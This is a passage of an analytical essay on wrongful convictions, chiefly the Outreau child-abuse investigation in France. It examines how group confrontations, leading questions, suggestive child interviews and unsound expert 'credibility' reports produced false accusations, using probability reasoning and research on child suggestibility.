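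Some provinces have changed who makes the decisions in criminal cases. In British Columbia, New Brunswick and Quebec, a prosecutor must approve charges before the police can lay them, and sometimes a different prosecutor then takes the case to trial. Alberta's guidelines encourage prosecutors to seek a second opinion from a colleague not involved in the case. Manitoba tightened its policy on jail informants after Cory's report, according to Manitoba Justice.

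Accused people seldom succeed when they allege tunnel vision in court. Of the six rulings since 2011 that the prosecutors chose to summarise, only *Iskander* contains a finding that an investigator had tunnel vision. An inquiry can start from proven innocence and examine why the police went wrong, while a trial judge has to decide whether the evidence proves guilt without yet knowing whether they did.

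### A commission to review convictions

Cory also recommended an independent body, on the British model, to review claims of wrongful conviction. For more than twenty years after his report, the federal justice minister continued to review these claims and could order a new trial or refer a case to an appeal court.

Walter Gillespie and Robert Mailman, convicted in 1984 of a murder in Saint John, New Brunswick, had to use the minister's procedure. Gillespie served 21 years and Mailman 18 before being paroled. The minister ordered a new trial in late 2023, and a judge found them not guilty in January 2024 after the prosecution offered no evidence. Country 94's *Tunnel vision led to wrongful convictions in Saint John murder* (2025) reported that a retired police officer who reviewed the investigation blamed the convictions largely on tunnel vision. The detectives had relied heavily on a witness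 whose statements were inconsistent and uncorroborated. Like the Morin and Sophonow investigations, this one took place in the early 1980s, so it is not evidence of whether the later reforms have worked, and a wrongful conviction from the past few years might not come to light for decades.

In December 2024 Parliament passed the Miscarriage of Justice Review Commission Act, which transfers the minister's review power to an independent commission. The commission needs commissioners, staff and an office before it can take cases, and until then the minister's officials continue to handle applications. It will normally review a case only after the trial and appeals are over.

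## The Outreau investigation, 2000–2002

In 2001, Fabrice Burgaud, an investigating judge in the Channel port of Boulogne-sur-Mer, took on a child-abuse case. He had left France's national school for magistrates in September 2000, and Boulogne was his first post. The court's only other investigating judge was almost as new.

### Abuse in one family

The abuse that started the case was real. The family lived on a housing estate in the neighbouring town of Outreau, and social workers had known them since 1992. In February 2000 a children's judge moved three boys into foster homes after their mother, Myriam Badaoui, reported her husband's violence. Their older half-brother was already in care. Late that year the boys began telling their foster carers about sexual abuse at home, and in January 2001 the three oldest repeated their accounts to the police. They also gave the first names of other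 adults they said had been present.

Police detained the parents on 20 February and brought them before Burgaud two days later. The husband denied everything. Badaoui, who had told the police she took no part, admitted to the judge that she had abused the boys. She confirmed that her husband had raped them and said that many people used to come to the flat. Both parents went to prison that day.

Houillon found very little physical evidence in the file. Police had seized more than 300 videotapes from the flat, and hospital records showed that two of the boys had been admitted repeatedly, sometimes for complaints that abuse could explain. The court had stopped the boys' visits home on 21 December, which gave the parents two months' warning, and Badaoui said her husband had used the time to throw things away.

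The case against everyone else therefore depended on people's statements. The main accusers were the boys, Badaoui, and a couple who knew the family, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque. Grenon and Delplanque admitted taking part, and they and the parents are the four adults whose convictions stand. Burgaud had good reason to take these accusers seriously at first, because the boys had told the truth about their parents, and "David" and "Aurélie" were among the first names they had given the police.

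### How the list of accused grew

The police made a first round of arrests on 6 March 2001. The boys had also accused a man born with a severe disability, who could not speak or dress himself. A psychiatrist examined him and reported that he did not understand the questions. His mother telephoned Burgaud and asked him to see her son in person. By her account, Burgaud answered that the police would fetch her son if she did not take him to a second expert, and then hung up. The second expert reached the same conclusion.

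Burgaud never charged the man. The prosecutor and the next investigating judge proposed dropping the matter because his mental state removed his criminal responsibility, not because the evidence was lacking. Yet he could barely coordinate his movements, which made him a very unlikely culprit. That should have prompted a closer check of what the boys had said about other people outside the family.

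In April Burgaud charged Roselyne Godard, whom the boys knew as the baker, on their word alone. All four had picked out her photograph, but one said that she had done nothing and accused her husband instead. Another misidentified her husband, said she had six children when she had one, and described a bloody fight that none of his brothers mentioned. Burgaud asked her to explain why four children questioned in separate rooms had made similar statements about her.

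More arrests followed in November 2001 and February 2002. The suspects now included Pierre Martel, a taxi driver who had driven Badaoui, and Alain and Odile Marécaux, a couple from outside the estate. The accusers had named many others, and Badaoui even accused people she had passed in the courthouse corridors. On 5 October 2001 Burgaud asked Delplanque about sixteen adults who had not been charged, telling him each time that the investigation had revealed their involvement. Delplanque agreed that many of them were involved.

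François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner who directed the inquiry from Lille, told parliament that if his officers had kept listening to Badaoui, half of Outreau would have been accused and the other half victims. The officers therefore looked for other evidence, or at least statements from other adults. Gérald Lesigne, the prosecutor in Boulogne, noticed a similar problem in 2002, when the children began to identify almost anyone as an abuser. He discussed it with Burgaud, and as a result they left some people uncharged.

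That protected people the accusers named late, but not those already in prison on the word of the same accusers. Philippe Lescène, Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, made this point to the judge in August 2002. He listed fourteen uncharged adults, including two doctors and two bailiffs. Some of the fourteen faced allegations as serious as those against Lavier, and he asked whether she too would have avoided charges if her accusers had named her later.

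### Three accusers in one room

Masson's search for a second adult was a sensible safeguard, provided that the second adult did not just repeat what the first had said. French judges can test this in a confrontation, a hearing that brings accuser and accused face to face. Fourteen of the seventeen confrontations in the Outreau file were group hearings.

Houillon found that the confrontations followed a fixed order. Burgaud reminded Badaoui of her earlier statement and had her confirm it. He then asked the suspect, who usually denied it. After that he turned to Grenon and Delplanque, who had just heard Badaoui's version and usually agreed with it in vaguer terms.

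On 17 January 2002 Burgaud questioned the suspect Thierry Dausque, who had no lawyer with him. Badaoui said that Dausque had come to the flat in 1998, well before Christmas. Delplanque also said 1998, as did Grenon, who placed it before December, perhaps in October or November. Badaoui said that Dausque wore a tracksuit and gave the colour and brand of his clothes. Grenon said that he often wore a tracksuit, and Delplanque confirmed it. Burgaud then asked Dausque to explain how three people held in three different prisons, who could not have conferred, had made such precise and matching statements.

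The statements were imprecise, since none of the three could give a date. Some of the accused had been able to consult the file and read what others had said, so holding them in separate prisons did not keep their accounts independent. Grenon was already out of prison by then, as the appeal judges had confirmed her release the previous September. All three were in the same office when they made the statements.

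Burgaud told the parliamentary inquiry that he had hesitated for a long time over the method. He had already questioned everyone separately, and he hoped that people would challenge one another's accounts. Separate hearings would also have taken time. Houillon estimated that the file would have needed nearly fifty, while most of the suspects waited in prison. But the defence lawyers were prepared to accept that delay, and at least five suspects asked for separate confrontations, which Burgaud refused. His successor, Cyril Lacombe, took over in September 2002 and turned down the outstanding requests the next day. He told Sandrine Lavier's lawyer that nothing new justified "new" separate confrontations, although she had never had one.

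An invented example shows how much this method cost. Suppose that a suspect starts with a 20 percent chance of being guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each accuser is four times likelier to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent, say 40 percent against 10. If three people accuse him independently, the judge can multiply the odds three times:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94 percent. Now suppose that the second and third accusers listen to the first and agree with her whatever the truth is. They would be just as likely to accuse an innocent man as a guilty one, so each has a likelihood ratio of one:

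1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1

The probability is now 50 percent. The judge has heard three accusations in both cases, and the written record may look much the same.

Grenon and Delplanque were probably not just repeating what others had said, since they had been in the flat and knew some of what had happened there. If each of them had a ratio of 1.5, the probability would be 69 percent. But Burgaud's question to the suspects assumed that the accusations were fully independent. In September 2001 he asked Roselyne Godard how seven people, the three adults and the four boys, could accuse her without having conferred. On the figures above, seven independent accusations would put the odds at 4,096 to 1. In fact, social workers had been trying since April to arrange meetings between the brothers.

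The group hearings would have damaged a sound case too. If a suspect had been guilty, separate questioning might have raised the judge's confidence in that suspect's guilt from 50 to 94 percent.

### Questions that supplied the answer

Delplanque did not always confirm Badaoui's accusations immediately. On 5 October 2001 he told the judge, Burgaud, that he knew nobody called Daniel Legrand or Alain Marécaux. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of them, and then whether they had threatened him. Delplanque said no, because he did not know them. Burgaud later asked whether he was quite certain that Marécaux had not raped the children, and Delplanque changed his answer.

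At a hearing the following February, Delplanque said that Karine Duchochois, a young mother, had taken no part in the abuse. When Burgaud read out his earlier accusation against her, Delplanque repeated it. Asked why he kept changing his story, he said he was fed up.

Grenon withdrew her accusation against Martel, the taxi driver, in January 2002. Judge Burgaud asked why she had made it, and the clerk noted that she was crying and trembling. She said that Martel had not threatened her but was looking at her strangely. Burgaud asked again whether Martel had raped children, yes or no, and she said yes. Delplanque and another suspect withdrew their statements about Martel the same day and did not reinstate them.

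As Houillon accepted, persistence by a judge is not improper in itself, since a frightened accomplice might well deny the truth at first and later admit it. But an exhausted person with nothing to reveal may also give in. Information that the judge did not already have, and that the police could check, would have distinguished the two. Burgaud often made this test impossible by supplying the information himself. In May 2001 Badaoui said that she had never seen Roselyne Godard do anything to the boys, but had once found one of them injured just after Godard visited. Burgaud told Badaoui what the boys had alleged, and she replied that this explained the injury.

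In June 2001, Grenon told Burgaud that three men had come to her home to threaten her. She described them as strangers aged 30 or 40, of mixed race, one or two with an odd accent. In September, Burgaud asked her whether the threats had not come from Daniel Legrand. She said she did not know him. Later in the same interview, she called Legrand the organiser of everything and said he had threatened to kill her. Burgaud did not ask how this fitted with her earlier account of the three strangers.

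The written record of these exchanges is imperfect because the judge dictated both questions and answers to his clerk. Duchochois and her lawyer said they had heard Badaoui date the crimes to November and December 1999, a month or more after Duchochois left Outreau, but the record gave only the year. Burgaud replied that nobody else in the room had heard those words, and Houillon could not establish who was right.

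### Photographs and a beard

Police usually mix photographs of suspects with photographs of people unconnected to the case to test the witness's reliability. A witness who picks one of the unconnected people has made a mistake. The first albums police showed the boys contained only people already accused, so any face a boy chose would count against one of them. Didier Wallet, a police captain with twenty years' experience, told parliament that the judge had ordered this. He knew it was not normal practice but did not suggest another method.

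Badaoui identified Odile Marécaux from a sheet of photographs of four women. The other three lived on or near Badaoui's estate, so she only had to choose the one who was not a neighbour. She also mentioned blonde streaks and a black suit, and Marécaux's photograph showed blonde streaks and a black jacket. Marécaux produced dated pictures from the period of the alleged crimes showing her without the streaks.

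One of the boys picked out Martel's son from photographs of minors, although both of Martel's children were over twenty. The same boy had said that Martel was at the flat on Mother's Day 2000, the only exact date anyone gave for him. Martel had spent that day at a golf competition. His lawyer asked in May 2002 for this alibi to be checked, Burgaud agreed in June, and the police confirmed it. By then Martel had been under suspicion for many months, and he was still sent to trial.

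In June 2001 a social worker passed on to the police gossip from the small town of Samer that Alain Marécaux had shaved off his goatee and moustache. Detectives questioned his barber, who said that the beard had rounded the lower part of his face but that anyone who knew him would still have recognised him easily. Lesigne wrote in his final submission, in March 2003, that Marécaux had tried to alter his appearance during the investigation, and cited the barber as saying that the changes had substantially modified the outline of his face. Lesigne later conceded to parliament that his wording had been inappropriate. Even an accurate report would have been weak evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio close to one, because innocent men also shave off their beards.

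### The name Daniel Legrand

Badaoui's account expanded from a few neighbours to an international ring. In May 2001 she said that the man who ran the local sex shop had found the customers. In June she wrote to Burgaud that she admitted abusing children but had taken no part in a "network". In another letter she complained that the more she told the truth, the more he tried to make her lie. The lawyer who took over her defence that summer denied that the judge had traded release for names, though she could vouch only for the time after she took the case.

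On 27 August 2001 Badaoui came before Burgaud without a lawyer. He asked her where in Belgium her sons had gone. Her recorded answer runs, unusually, to 33 lines without a further question. It includes the statement that the owner "s'appelle bien Daniel Legrand" (is indeed called Daniel Legrand) and that his son, also called Daniel Legrand, had also taken part, although Badaoui did not know either man.

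Houillon thought the word "bien" made sense only if someone had already mentioned the name to her. Burgaud firmly denied doing so. He said she had earlier spoken of a "Dada" or "Dany", and that he would have recorded any other question. The clerk who was present could not remember. Another clerk explained that the judge often combined two or three questions and their answers when he dictated, so he could have left out a question without meaning to hide it. Masson also suspected that Burgaud had pointed to the person he wanted identified. Without a recording, this remains a hypothesis, as Houillon acknowledged.

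The same interview contained a reason to distrust Badaoui. She admitted that in 1998 the family had blamed an outsider for abuse her husband had committed. One of her sons had already told the police in January that this story was a lie. Burgaud did not send for the 1998 file on his own initiative. Odile Marécaux's lawyer asked for it in January 2002. The copy arrived months later without the medical report of 6 January 1999, which had found no sign of abuse.

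Houillon considered this report decisive for Odile Marécaux, whom the accusers placed at the flat in November 1998. That seems too strong, because such injuries heal within six weeks, according to the medical opinion he cited, so the doctor could have expected to see traces only of abuse committed after about 25 November. The lie was much better evidence for the defence, because it showed that Badaoui had accused an innocent man before and had persuaded her children to support her.

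Police arrested the older Legrand in November 2001, after he had spent the night in his car because his sister-in-law had locked him out. He was a metalworker who earned 8,000 francs a month, about 1,200 euros. Detectives looked for the sex shops and the Belgian farm that Badaoui said were his, but found no deed, lease, tax record or bank account to support her claim. The parents had two months of warning, which might explain why the tapes had vanished from their flat but not why an international trade left no money behind. In June 2002, Burgaud still told Badaoui that the investigation had shown Legrand to be one of the ring's most important members, and asked her to confirm it.

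Legrand also had a large cyst that deformed his face until surgeons removed it in October 1998. His lawyer asked the three accusers whether they remembered anything unusual about his face in 1998 or 1999. None did, although Badaoui had just described the clothes he wore on a visit in 1996. In his June interview with Badaoui, Burgaud proposed a new timetable, in which Legrand came in 1996, stayed away during 1997, and returned only after the operation. She agreed. By proposing this timetable, the judge removed part of the contradiction and lost a chance to find out whether she had ever seen Legrand.

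### The invented murder

On 4 January 2002 the younger Daniel Legrand wrote to Burgaud from prison that Badaoui's husband had raped and killed a little Belgian girl. He sent the same letter to the television channel France 3, which reported it although the police had asked it to wait.

Lesigne added the alleged murder to Burgaud's investigation on 9 January. Masson would have preferred to question Badaoui in police custody, where his officers, who had never interviewed her, could have formed their own view of her. The prosecutor had a respectable reason for his choice, since suspects could have a lawyer present when the judge questioned them but not when the police did.

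Burgaud saw Badaoui the same day. He read the letter aloud to her and then asked whether it was true or invented. She said it was true and added that the girl wore a blue tracksuit with a white rabbit on the top and patterned red shoes. Police searched for a body with mechanical diggers and a helicopter and found nothing. No girl of that description was missing in Belgium.

On 19 February Legrand told Burgaud that he had made the whole thing up. He had seen that Grenon confessed and went free, and hoped for the same. He also wanted to trap Badaoui by showing that she would confirm a story he knew to be false.

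The false accusation was reckless, and for a few weeks it made the case against everyone in prison look far worse, but it was also the closest thing to a controlled test in the whole investigation. If Badaoui would confirm a false accusation as readily as a true one, her confirmation had a likelihood ratio of one and should not have changed the odds against anybody. One test cannot prove that she always did this, and she may have been reacting to hearing a judge read the letter aloud, but Burgaud had put many other accusations to her in much the same way.

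French police told their Belgian colleagues that the murder was an invention, that the children had started to make things up after so many interviews, and that Badaoui's statements were unreliable because she said yes to whatever anyone put to her. The Belgian officers recorded this in a note on 1 March, which reached Burgaud's file that month.

On 19 April 2002 Burgaud split the murder from the main case into a separate investigation. Nobody could appeal, because the law treated this as an administrative step. The defence lawyers lost access to that part of the file, and with it their best evidence that the chief accuser invented things. When they raised the murder at the trial, they were told that the inquiry was still open.

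Several of them believed he had done it to save the prosecution. One, William Julié, called it the practice of a bandit. Houillon also suggested a more mundane motive. Burgaud had learned that April that he would be moving to a post in Paris, and a murder inquiry without a body could have kept the main case open long after he left.

### The warnings and the second judge

Burgaud told the parliamentary inquiry that neither the prosecutor, the chief prosecutor at the appeal court, the investigating chamber nor anyone else had said at the time that he was on the wrong track. But several people without power over the investigation had tried to tell him something like that.

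Maurice Marlière, a former investigating judge who ruled on detention in the case as a liberty and custody judge (JLD), told Burgaud that he disagreed with confronting one suspect with three accusers at once. Fabienne Roy-Nansion, who defended Delplanque, went to see Burgaud one evening with another lawyer and suggested separate hearings with more open questions. Delplanque had confessed and was one of the three accusers, so she was not protecting an innocent client. Burgaud listened politely and said that the idea was not stupid but that he did not share it. Masson's officers warned Burgaud that arresting everyone the accusers named was risky. In July 2002 Masson's final report stated that the police had found no organised ring and that the truth seemed "much simpler and much more sordid". Burgaud had received the report in advance for comment and made none.

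According to the justice ministry, the president of the court telephoned Burgaud in May 2002 and offered him a second investigating judge. Burgaud answered that he had not asked for one and would rather have other work taken off him. The president of the investigating chamber also suggested a second judge that spring, partly so that someone else would look at the file. Burgaud replied that he talked regularly with the prosecutor.

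Lesigne was a poor substitute for a second judge. As early as June 2001 he told his superiors that a trade in child pornography was established, although nothing in the file proved it. He approved every extension of the investigation that Burgaud requested and never asked for additional inquiries. A clerk who had worked in the office for five years recalled that Burgaud's predecessor stood up to Lesigne, but doubted that Burgaud was confident enough to do the same. Lesigne and Burgaud worked from the same file and the same early theory, so their agreement was little better as corroboration than Delplanque's agreement with Badaoui.

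Burgaud's defence is therefore partly true, because nobody with the authority to correct him did so, and those who objected could only offer advice. He also told parliament that new judges were not well enough prepared for such a post and that he would no longer work in the same way. Raoult, in *Question écrite n° 100299*, complained to the justice minister that official inspectors had found no fault or error on Burgaud's part. The minister still sent Burgaud's and Lesigne's cases to the magistrates' disciplinary council, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. AFP's *French judge rapped over child sex trial fiasco* (2009) reported that the council gave Burgaud a reprimand, the lightest penalty available.

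## The children's statements and the court psychologists at Outreau

The group hearings explain much of the agreement among the three adult accusers. The four boys' accounts began to converge earlier, in their foster homes, where well-meaning adults wrote down what the boys said, asked them for more and passed it on.

### What the foster carers wrote down

The boys had suffered real abuse, and their carers were right to report it. As the arrests continued, more than twenty children went into foster care. Each carer took notes for a social worker, who wrote a report, and the head of the local service informed the prosecutor. Henri Villeneuve, who ran the social work team in Boulogne, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that carers had instructions to write down spontaneous remarks and ask no questions. He admitted that practice varied because their training was rather brief. Readers of the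 reports could not tell whether a child had volunteered something or was answering an adult.

A note of 7 June 2001 records one of these conversations. A boy mentioned a doctor. His carer asked what the doctor used to do, and the boy replied that the doctor treated him. When she pressed him a little, he described abuse. She telephoned his brother's carer, and the brother also remembered a doctor and gave a name. A third carer, who lived opposite the second, added that a girl in her care was afraid of the doctor, and that a doctor with the same surname had signed the girl's health record. A carer's telephone call linked the first two children's accounts, and many small children are afraid of their doctor, so the evidence that three children were pointing to one man was weaker than it seemed on paper.

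On 15 June one of the boys wrote down a "madame marico" and said he did not know her first name. In the carers' version she was Odile, the wife of a bailiff with an office in Samer and a house in Wirwignes. Those details pointed to Odile Marécaux, but a detective could not tell how many of them came from the boy. His carer also sent a list of fifteen names, with notes in her handwriting on who the people were and what they had done. One entry was "Dany legrand – en Belgique". Burgaud could therefore have known the name ten weeks before Badaoui gave it to him, though the list does not prove that he suggested it to her.

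One carer told the police that she believed the boys, but cautiously, and that she had set traps for one of them. Her son had offered the boy two desserts if he would admit to lying, and the boy refused. This tested whether he would stick to his story, but a child who has come to believe something false will stick to it too. In December 2001, Burgaud asked a boy to say who had hurt him, and the boy gave 27 names. His carer added that he had given her about forty.

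The children could also talk to each other, as several lived in Samer and went to the same schools. One of the four boys said that twins had come to find him in the canteen to tell him what had happened to them. Police summoned the most frequent accusers on the same days, so they waited together. During one such wait, in November 2001, a carer greeted a man coming out of an office, and one of the boys immediately said that this man had abused him. A few days later he said he had recognised three men at the police station. The prosecutor, the investigating judge and the appeal judges left this flood of accusations out of the documents that sent the suspects to trial.

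The inquiry was gentler with the carers than with their supervisors, who should have reminded them to be careful. It found no document in which a police officer or magistrate had asked how the carers obtained so much information.

### A hundred interviews and seven recordings

Between March 2001 and July 2002, the police and the judge conducted about a hundred interviews with 44 children, the youngest aged four. Two of the boys gave seven interviews each and also saw court psychologists in 2001, 2002 and 2004. On 6 March 2001, the day of the first wave of arrests, officers questioned sixteen children, starting with a four-year-old girl at 7.25 in the morning. Captain Didier Wallet, the only member of the children's unit with any training in questioning children, conducted ten of those interviews.

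Some children flatly contradicted the accusers, saying that they did not know the people concerned or that a boy was lying, but investigators did not become more sceptical. Burgaud began several of his own interviews with children by reminding them of what they had already said. Blandine Lejeune, a defence lawyer, objected that this made it hard for a child to take anything back, and that Burgaud could simply have asked what had happened.

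The murder that the younger Daniel Legrand invented in January 2002 shows unusually clearly how ideas reached the children. No child had mentioned a killing before his claim, but several described one afterwards, and their accounts differed. One of the boys said the victim wore a red dress, whereas Badaoui had said a blue tracksuit, and a girl from another family said the murder happened in a car park. The children had apparently picked up the idea from adults, other children or the television news, and supplied the details themselves.

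Recordings would have helped to trace such ideas back to particular questions. The law, which parliament later tightened, already provided for filming interviews with child victims, but officers filmed only seven of about a hundred interviews. Their written records usually state that the child refused. The inquiry suspected that officers had encouraged many of these refusals because they lacked the equipment. There was also a better reason not to film, since the children said that their abusers had filmed them. Burgaud recorded none of his own interviews with children, saying that a camera would add to their trauma. His reason was humane, but an audio recording would have preserved his questions without a camera.

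Even the seven recordings had little influence. Officers made them in an ordinary office, with a fax machine rattling in the room. Burgaud authorised Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, Philippe Lescène, to watch the recordings of her children, but Lescène then discovered that nobody had made any. Members of the inquiry who watched one of the boys on film noticed how easily he gave exact dates for events long past, and doubted that he was speaking spontaneously.

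### Experiments on suggestion

Psychologists had studied these problems well before 2001. In their 1993 research review, *Suggestibility of the Child Witness*, Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck concluded that preschool children are usually more suggestible than older children and adults. They also found that even very young children can remember a great deal accurately.

Michelle Leichtman and Ceci (1995) tested two kinds of influence in the Sam Stone study. A stranger called Sam Stone visited nursery classes for about two minutes and did nothing remarkable. Before the visit, some of the 176 children heard stories about how clumsy he was. In the weeks after it, some answered leading questions about a torn book and a dirty teddy bear, neither of which he had touched. A new interviewer then asked what had happened. Of the children exposed to both influences, 46 percent of those aged three and four,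 and 30 percent of those aged five and six, said without further prompting that he had damaged the book, the bear or both. When the interviewer gently challenged them, 21 percent of the younger group still insisted that they had seen him do it. Children exposed to neither influence made hardly any such claims.

In the 1980s, staff at the McMartin preschool in California faced hundreds of allegations of abuse, and the prosecutions ended without a conviction. For *More Than Suggestion* (1998), Sena Garven and colleagues had a stranger visit a preschool and then asked 66 children misleading questions about him. With some of the children, they also used techniques from transcripts of the McMartin interviews, such as praising an accusation or mentioning what other children had said. Those children gave wrong answers 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for children who were asked only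 the misleading questions. In a second experiment, published in 2000, praise raised false claims of ordinary misbehaviour from 12 to 35 percent among children aged five to seven, and false claims of fantastic events, such as a helicopter ride, from 5 to 52 percent. The children largely repeated these claims in a later interview without praise.

The carers at Outreau did not use the McMartin methods, but they listened warmly to each new name and wrote it down. According to the review *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, even less direct influences, such as stereotypes, talk with other children and overheard adult conversations, can distort what preschoolers report, sometimes for up to a year. Age only roughly predicts which children will resist suggestion. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate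 and delayed suggestibility*, tested 454 children aged 10 to 15 and found that those who generally went along with other people were much more likely to accept leading questions.

None of these percentages applies directly to Outreau. *Lie for Me*, an experiment in which adults invited children to support a false statement, discusses two limits of such studies. The children know that nobody will suffer much from what they say, which may make them readier to agree. But researchers cannot ethically put them under the pressure that some real investigators have used.

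Repeated interviews are not necessarily harmful either. In *Preserving the Past*, a study of children with and without intellectual disabilities, children who had already been interviewed once answered later suggestive questions slightly more accurately than those who had not. An early, neutral interview seems to protect a memory. At Outreau, however, the boys had talked with their carers for weeks before a police officer first questioned them.

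The American NICHD protocol is meant to standardise such an interview. The interviewer first explains that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, lets the child practise by describing a neutral event, and then asks for everything that happened, leaving specific questions until last. Michael Lamb and colleagues, who helped to develop the protocol, reported in 2007 that interviewers who used it asked at least three times as many open questions as before, and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones. Jean-Luc Viaux, a psychologist who examined the boys at Outreau, testified under oath in May 2026 that he had adapted the protocol for the French justice ministry around the time it first appeared, and that it resurfaced in France only fifteen years later (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

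Research showing that some methods of questioning produce false statements cannot establish whether a particular child's statement is false, so it does not justify dismissing children. Late or partial disclosure is common among real victims. In a 2005 review, Kamala London and colleagues found that only about a third of adults who reported childhood sexual abuse had told anyone at the time. The Outreau boys told their carers the truth about their parents, but only after leaving home. Suggestive questioning also hurts real victims. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, a study of American cases that collapsed, found that such questioning often led to rather unbelievable claims, which can discredit a child who really was abused.

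### What "credible" meant

Burgaud had almost no physical evidence, so he turned to psychiatrists and psychologists. Between 2001 and 2004, such experts wrote 84 reports on the accused and the children. In 2001 he asked one psychologist, Marie-Christine Gryson-Dejehansart, to examine sixteen children and say how credible their statements were, and she found all sixteen credible.

She told the inquiry that she looked for signs that a child was reliving a traumatic scene, which she believed a child who was making things up could not show. She also used a checklist of features thought to mark a true account, such as coherence, context and incidental detail. But the carers' questions had been adding context and detail to the children's statements for months, which could raise their scores.

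A deeper problem is that the boys' parents had abused them. A boy in that position would probably show signs of trauma whether or not the baker or the bailiff had taken part. Suppose that 90 percent of such boys show them. The calculation for the bailiff is then:

likelihood ratio = P(trauma | bailiff guilty) / P(trauma | bailiff innocent) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

The finding supports the charge against the parents but does not change the probability that the bailiff was guilty. To learn anything about him, an expert would have had to assess each accusation separately, and even then could not have ruled out an honest mistake.

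In 2026 Paul Bensussan, a psychiatrist who worked for the Outreau defence, read deputies part of an expert report on one of the boys, then aged eight, who had described the murder of the girl in the red dress (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 34*, 2026). The boy was breathing hard and seemed to see the scene again, and the report concluded that nothing suggested he was inventing facts. Bensussan accepts that the boys suffered appalling abuse, but he thinks the murder never happened. He also thinks the boy was not lying, because he believed what he said. Bensussan is a contested witness, as many child-protection campaigners reject his views on custody disputes.

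When Burgaud ordered that report in February 2002, Legrand had already withdrawn his story and the judge had reason to worry about his accusers. He asked for new examinations of the four boys, the three main adult accusers and Legrand, with two psychologists for each person. This was a sensible precaution, but he kept the original psychologist in each pair and let that psychologist suggest the second. Gryson-Dejehansart proposed Viaux. Michel Emirzé, who had examined all the accused in 2001, recommended Serge Raymond. A second expert chosen this way is unlikely to err independently of the first, and neither pair reported a disagreement. Viaux later told the inquiry that he and his colleague had used different methods and left their differences of wording out of the joint report. The law required experts to state such differences.

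Emirzé and Raymond saw all four of their subjects on 11 July 2002, in at least three towns, and had written three of the four reports by that evening. Each report contained about half a page of analysis. They found Badaoui's statements credible and saw no pathological tendency to make things up, although she had confirmed the invented murder six months earlier. When Raymond assessed her, he had not read the fifty documents Burgaud had sent them.

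One psychologist, Emile Leprêtre, changed his mind about a girl's credibility. He sat in on her police interview in February 2002 and called her totally credible. In March he watched her describe the murder. She wandered around the office, handled the papers on the desk and seemed mainly to want the officer's attention, but the police wrote none of this down. This time Leprêtre concluded that her word deserved only limited trust. His was the only such finding in the examinations that Burgaud ordered, and no magistrate acted on it.

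In June 2002, the investigating chamber ruled, correctly, that a statement could be true or false however credible it was. But that October it refused to let Alain Marécaux call his family's doctors as witnesses on the credibility of one of his children, because the psychologist had already found the child credible.

In May 2005 the justice ministry told magistrates to stop using the word "credibility". Viaux says he has refused to answer questions about credibility since 1995. The 2006 inquiry countered that his report on the boys used the word "validity" for their testimony, which any judge would have taken to mean the same thing. He has his own reputation to defend, but in 2026 he made a similar complaint about the courts, saying that they had changed their wording but not their practice. He also told deputies that he still sees institutions distrust children every day. He advised clinicians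 neither to believe nor to disbelieve a child, but to work on making the child's account reliable. He therefore had reservations about the slogan "I believe you", which has been promoted by CIIVISE, the independent commission on incest. CIIVISE (2026) welcomed the deputies' report when they presented it in July.

### "Moral sense" and the "traits of sexual abusers"

Burgaud also asked the experts about the moral sense of each of the eighteen people under formal investigation and whether that person had traits typical of sexual abusers. One of the eighteen died in custody, and the other seventeen stood trial.

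The psychiatrists found a normal moral sense in everyone, though they hedged about some, writing only that Alain Marécaux "tells us" he has one. They found that nobody had the traits of an abuser. But they advised caution about Dominique Wiel, a worker-priest who lived near the family and was later acquitted, because he denied the allegations, although an innocent man would be expected to deny them too. Emirzé, the psychologist, noted that Wiel had not referred to moral values in conversation. Wiel wrote to the judge to ask why he should have brought up morality when discussing acts that had never taken place.

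Emirzé found some of the traits in all but four of the eighteen. He worked from a list of thirteen, including emotional immaturity, self-centredness, aggressiveness and difficulties in sexual life, and two were enough. Suppose that each trait occurs independently in one ordinary person in five. The chance that an ordinary person has at least two is then:

1 − 0.8¹³ − 13 × 0.2 × 0.8¹² ≈ 0.77

So the method would link about three quarters of ordinary people to the profile of an abuser. The actual results were much the same. Among the seventeen who stood trial, Emirzé found traits in three of the four whose convictions stand, and in ten of the thirteen whom the courts cleared:

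likelihood ratio = (3/4) / (10/13) ≈ 0.98

Seventeen people are too few for a precise estimate, and another passage of the inquiry's report gives the number with traits as ten, without naming them. On the named results, though, the test was no use for telling the guilty from the innocent. One of the four people it cleared, Aurélie Grenon, was guilty. Emirzé told the inquiry that the trial had made him question himself, and that psychiatrists recognise no standard abuser's personality.

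The prosecutor, the investigating judge and the investigating chamber all cited the psychologist's finding on Lavier, Wiel and Thierry Dausque and omitted the psychiatrists' contrary one. A judge who had considered both would have had reason to ask whether the question put to the experts made sense.

### Refused second opinions

The defence asked for new psychological and psychiatric reports, but the judge rejected every request that would have reopened the first ones, and the appeals failed. When Roselyne Godard complained about the conditions of her examination, the judge answered that the psychologist was competent and had not noticed any problem himself. Odile Marécaux objected that Gryson-Dejehansart had told one of the Marécaux children that his father was his attacker. She was told that there was no reason to doubt the expert's objectivity.

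There was at least a reason to question Gryson-Dejehansart's impartiality. Since 2000 she had chaired an association that helped children after court cases, and it received money from the Pas-de-Calais département, the local authority that was a civil party in the case. She replied that the grants only covered volunteers' expenses and that local magistrates, including the prosecutor, knew about the association. That may show that she hid nothing, but the defence needed to know about it too. The link came up only at the first trial, where the court removed her and appointed other experts.

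Some requests failed because of timing. Experts had filed most of their reports in 2001, but the defence received them between March and June 2002, when Burgaud was trying to finish the investigation. He then allowed ten days for objections. Lavier's lawyer received the psychologist's report on 25 March and learned only weeks later that the psychiatrists contradicted it. He asked for a new examination on 2 May, but the judge rejected the request as late, although the lawyer could not have pointed out the contradiction within the ten days. A law of March 2004 extended the minimum period to fifteen days and made an exception for new information. The inquiry also wanted standard instructions for experts that would separate the work of psychologists from that of psychiatrists, but a deputy complained in a question published by the Assemblée nationale that nothing had come of the inquiry's proposals.

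### The Angers case

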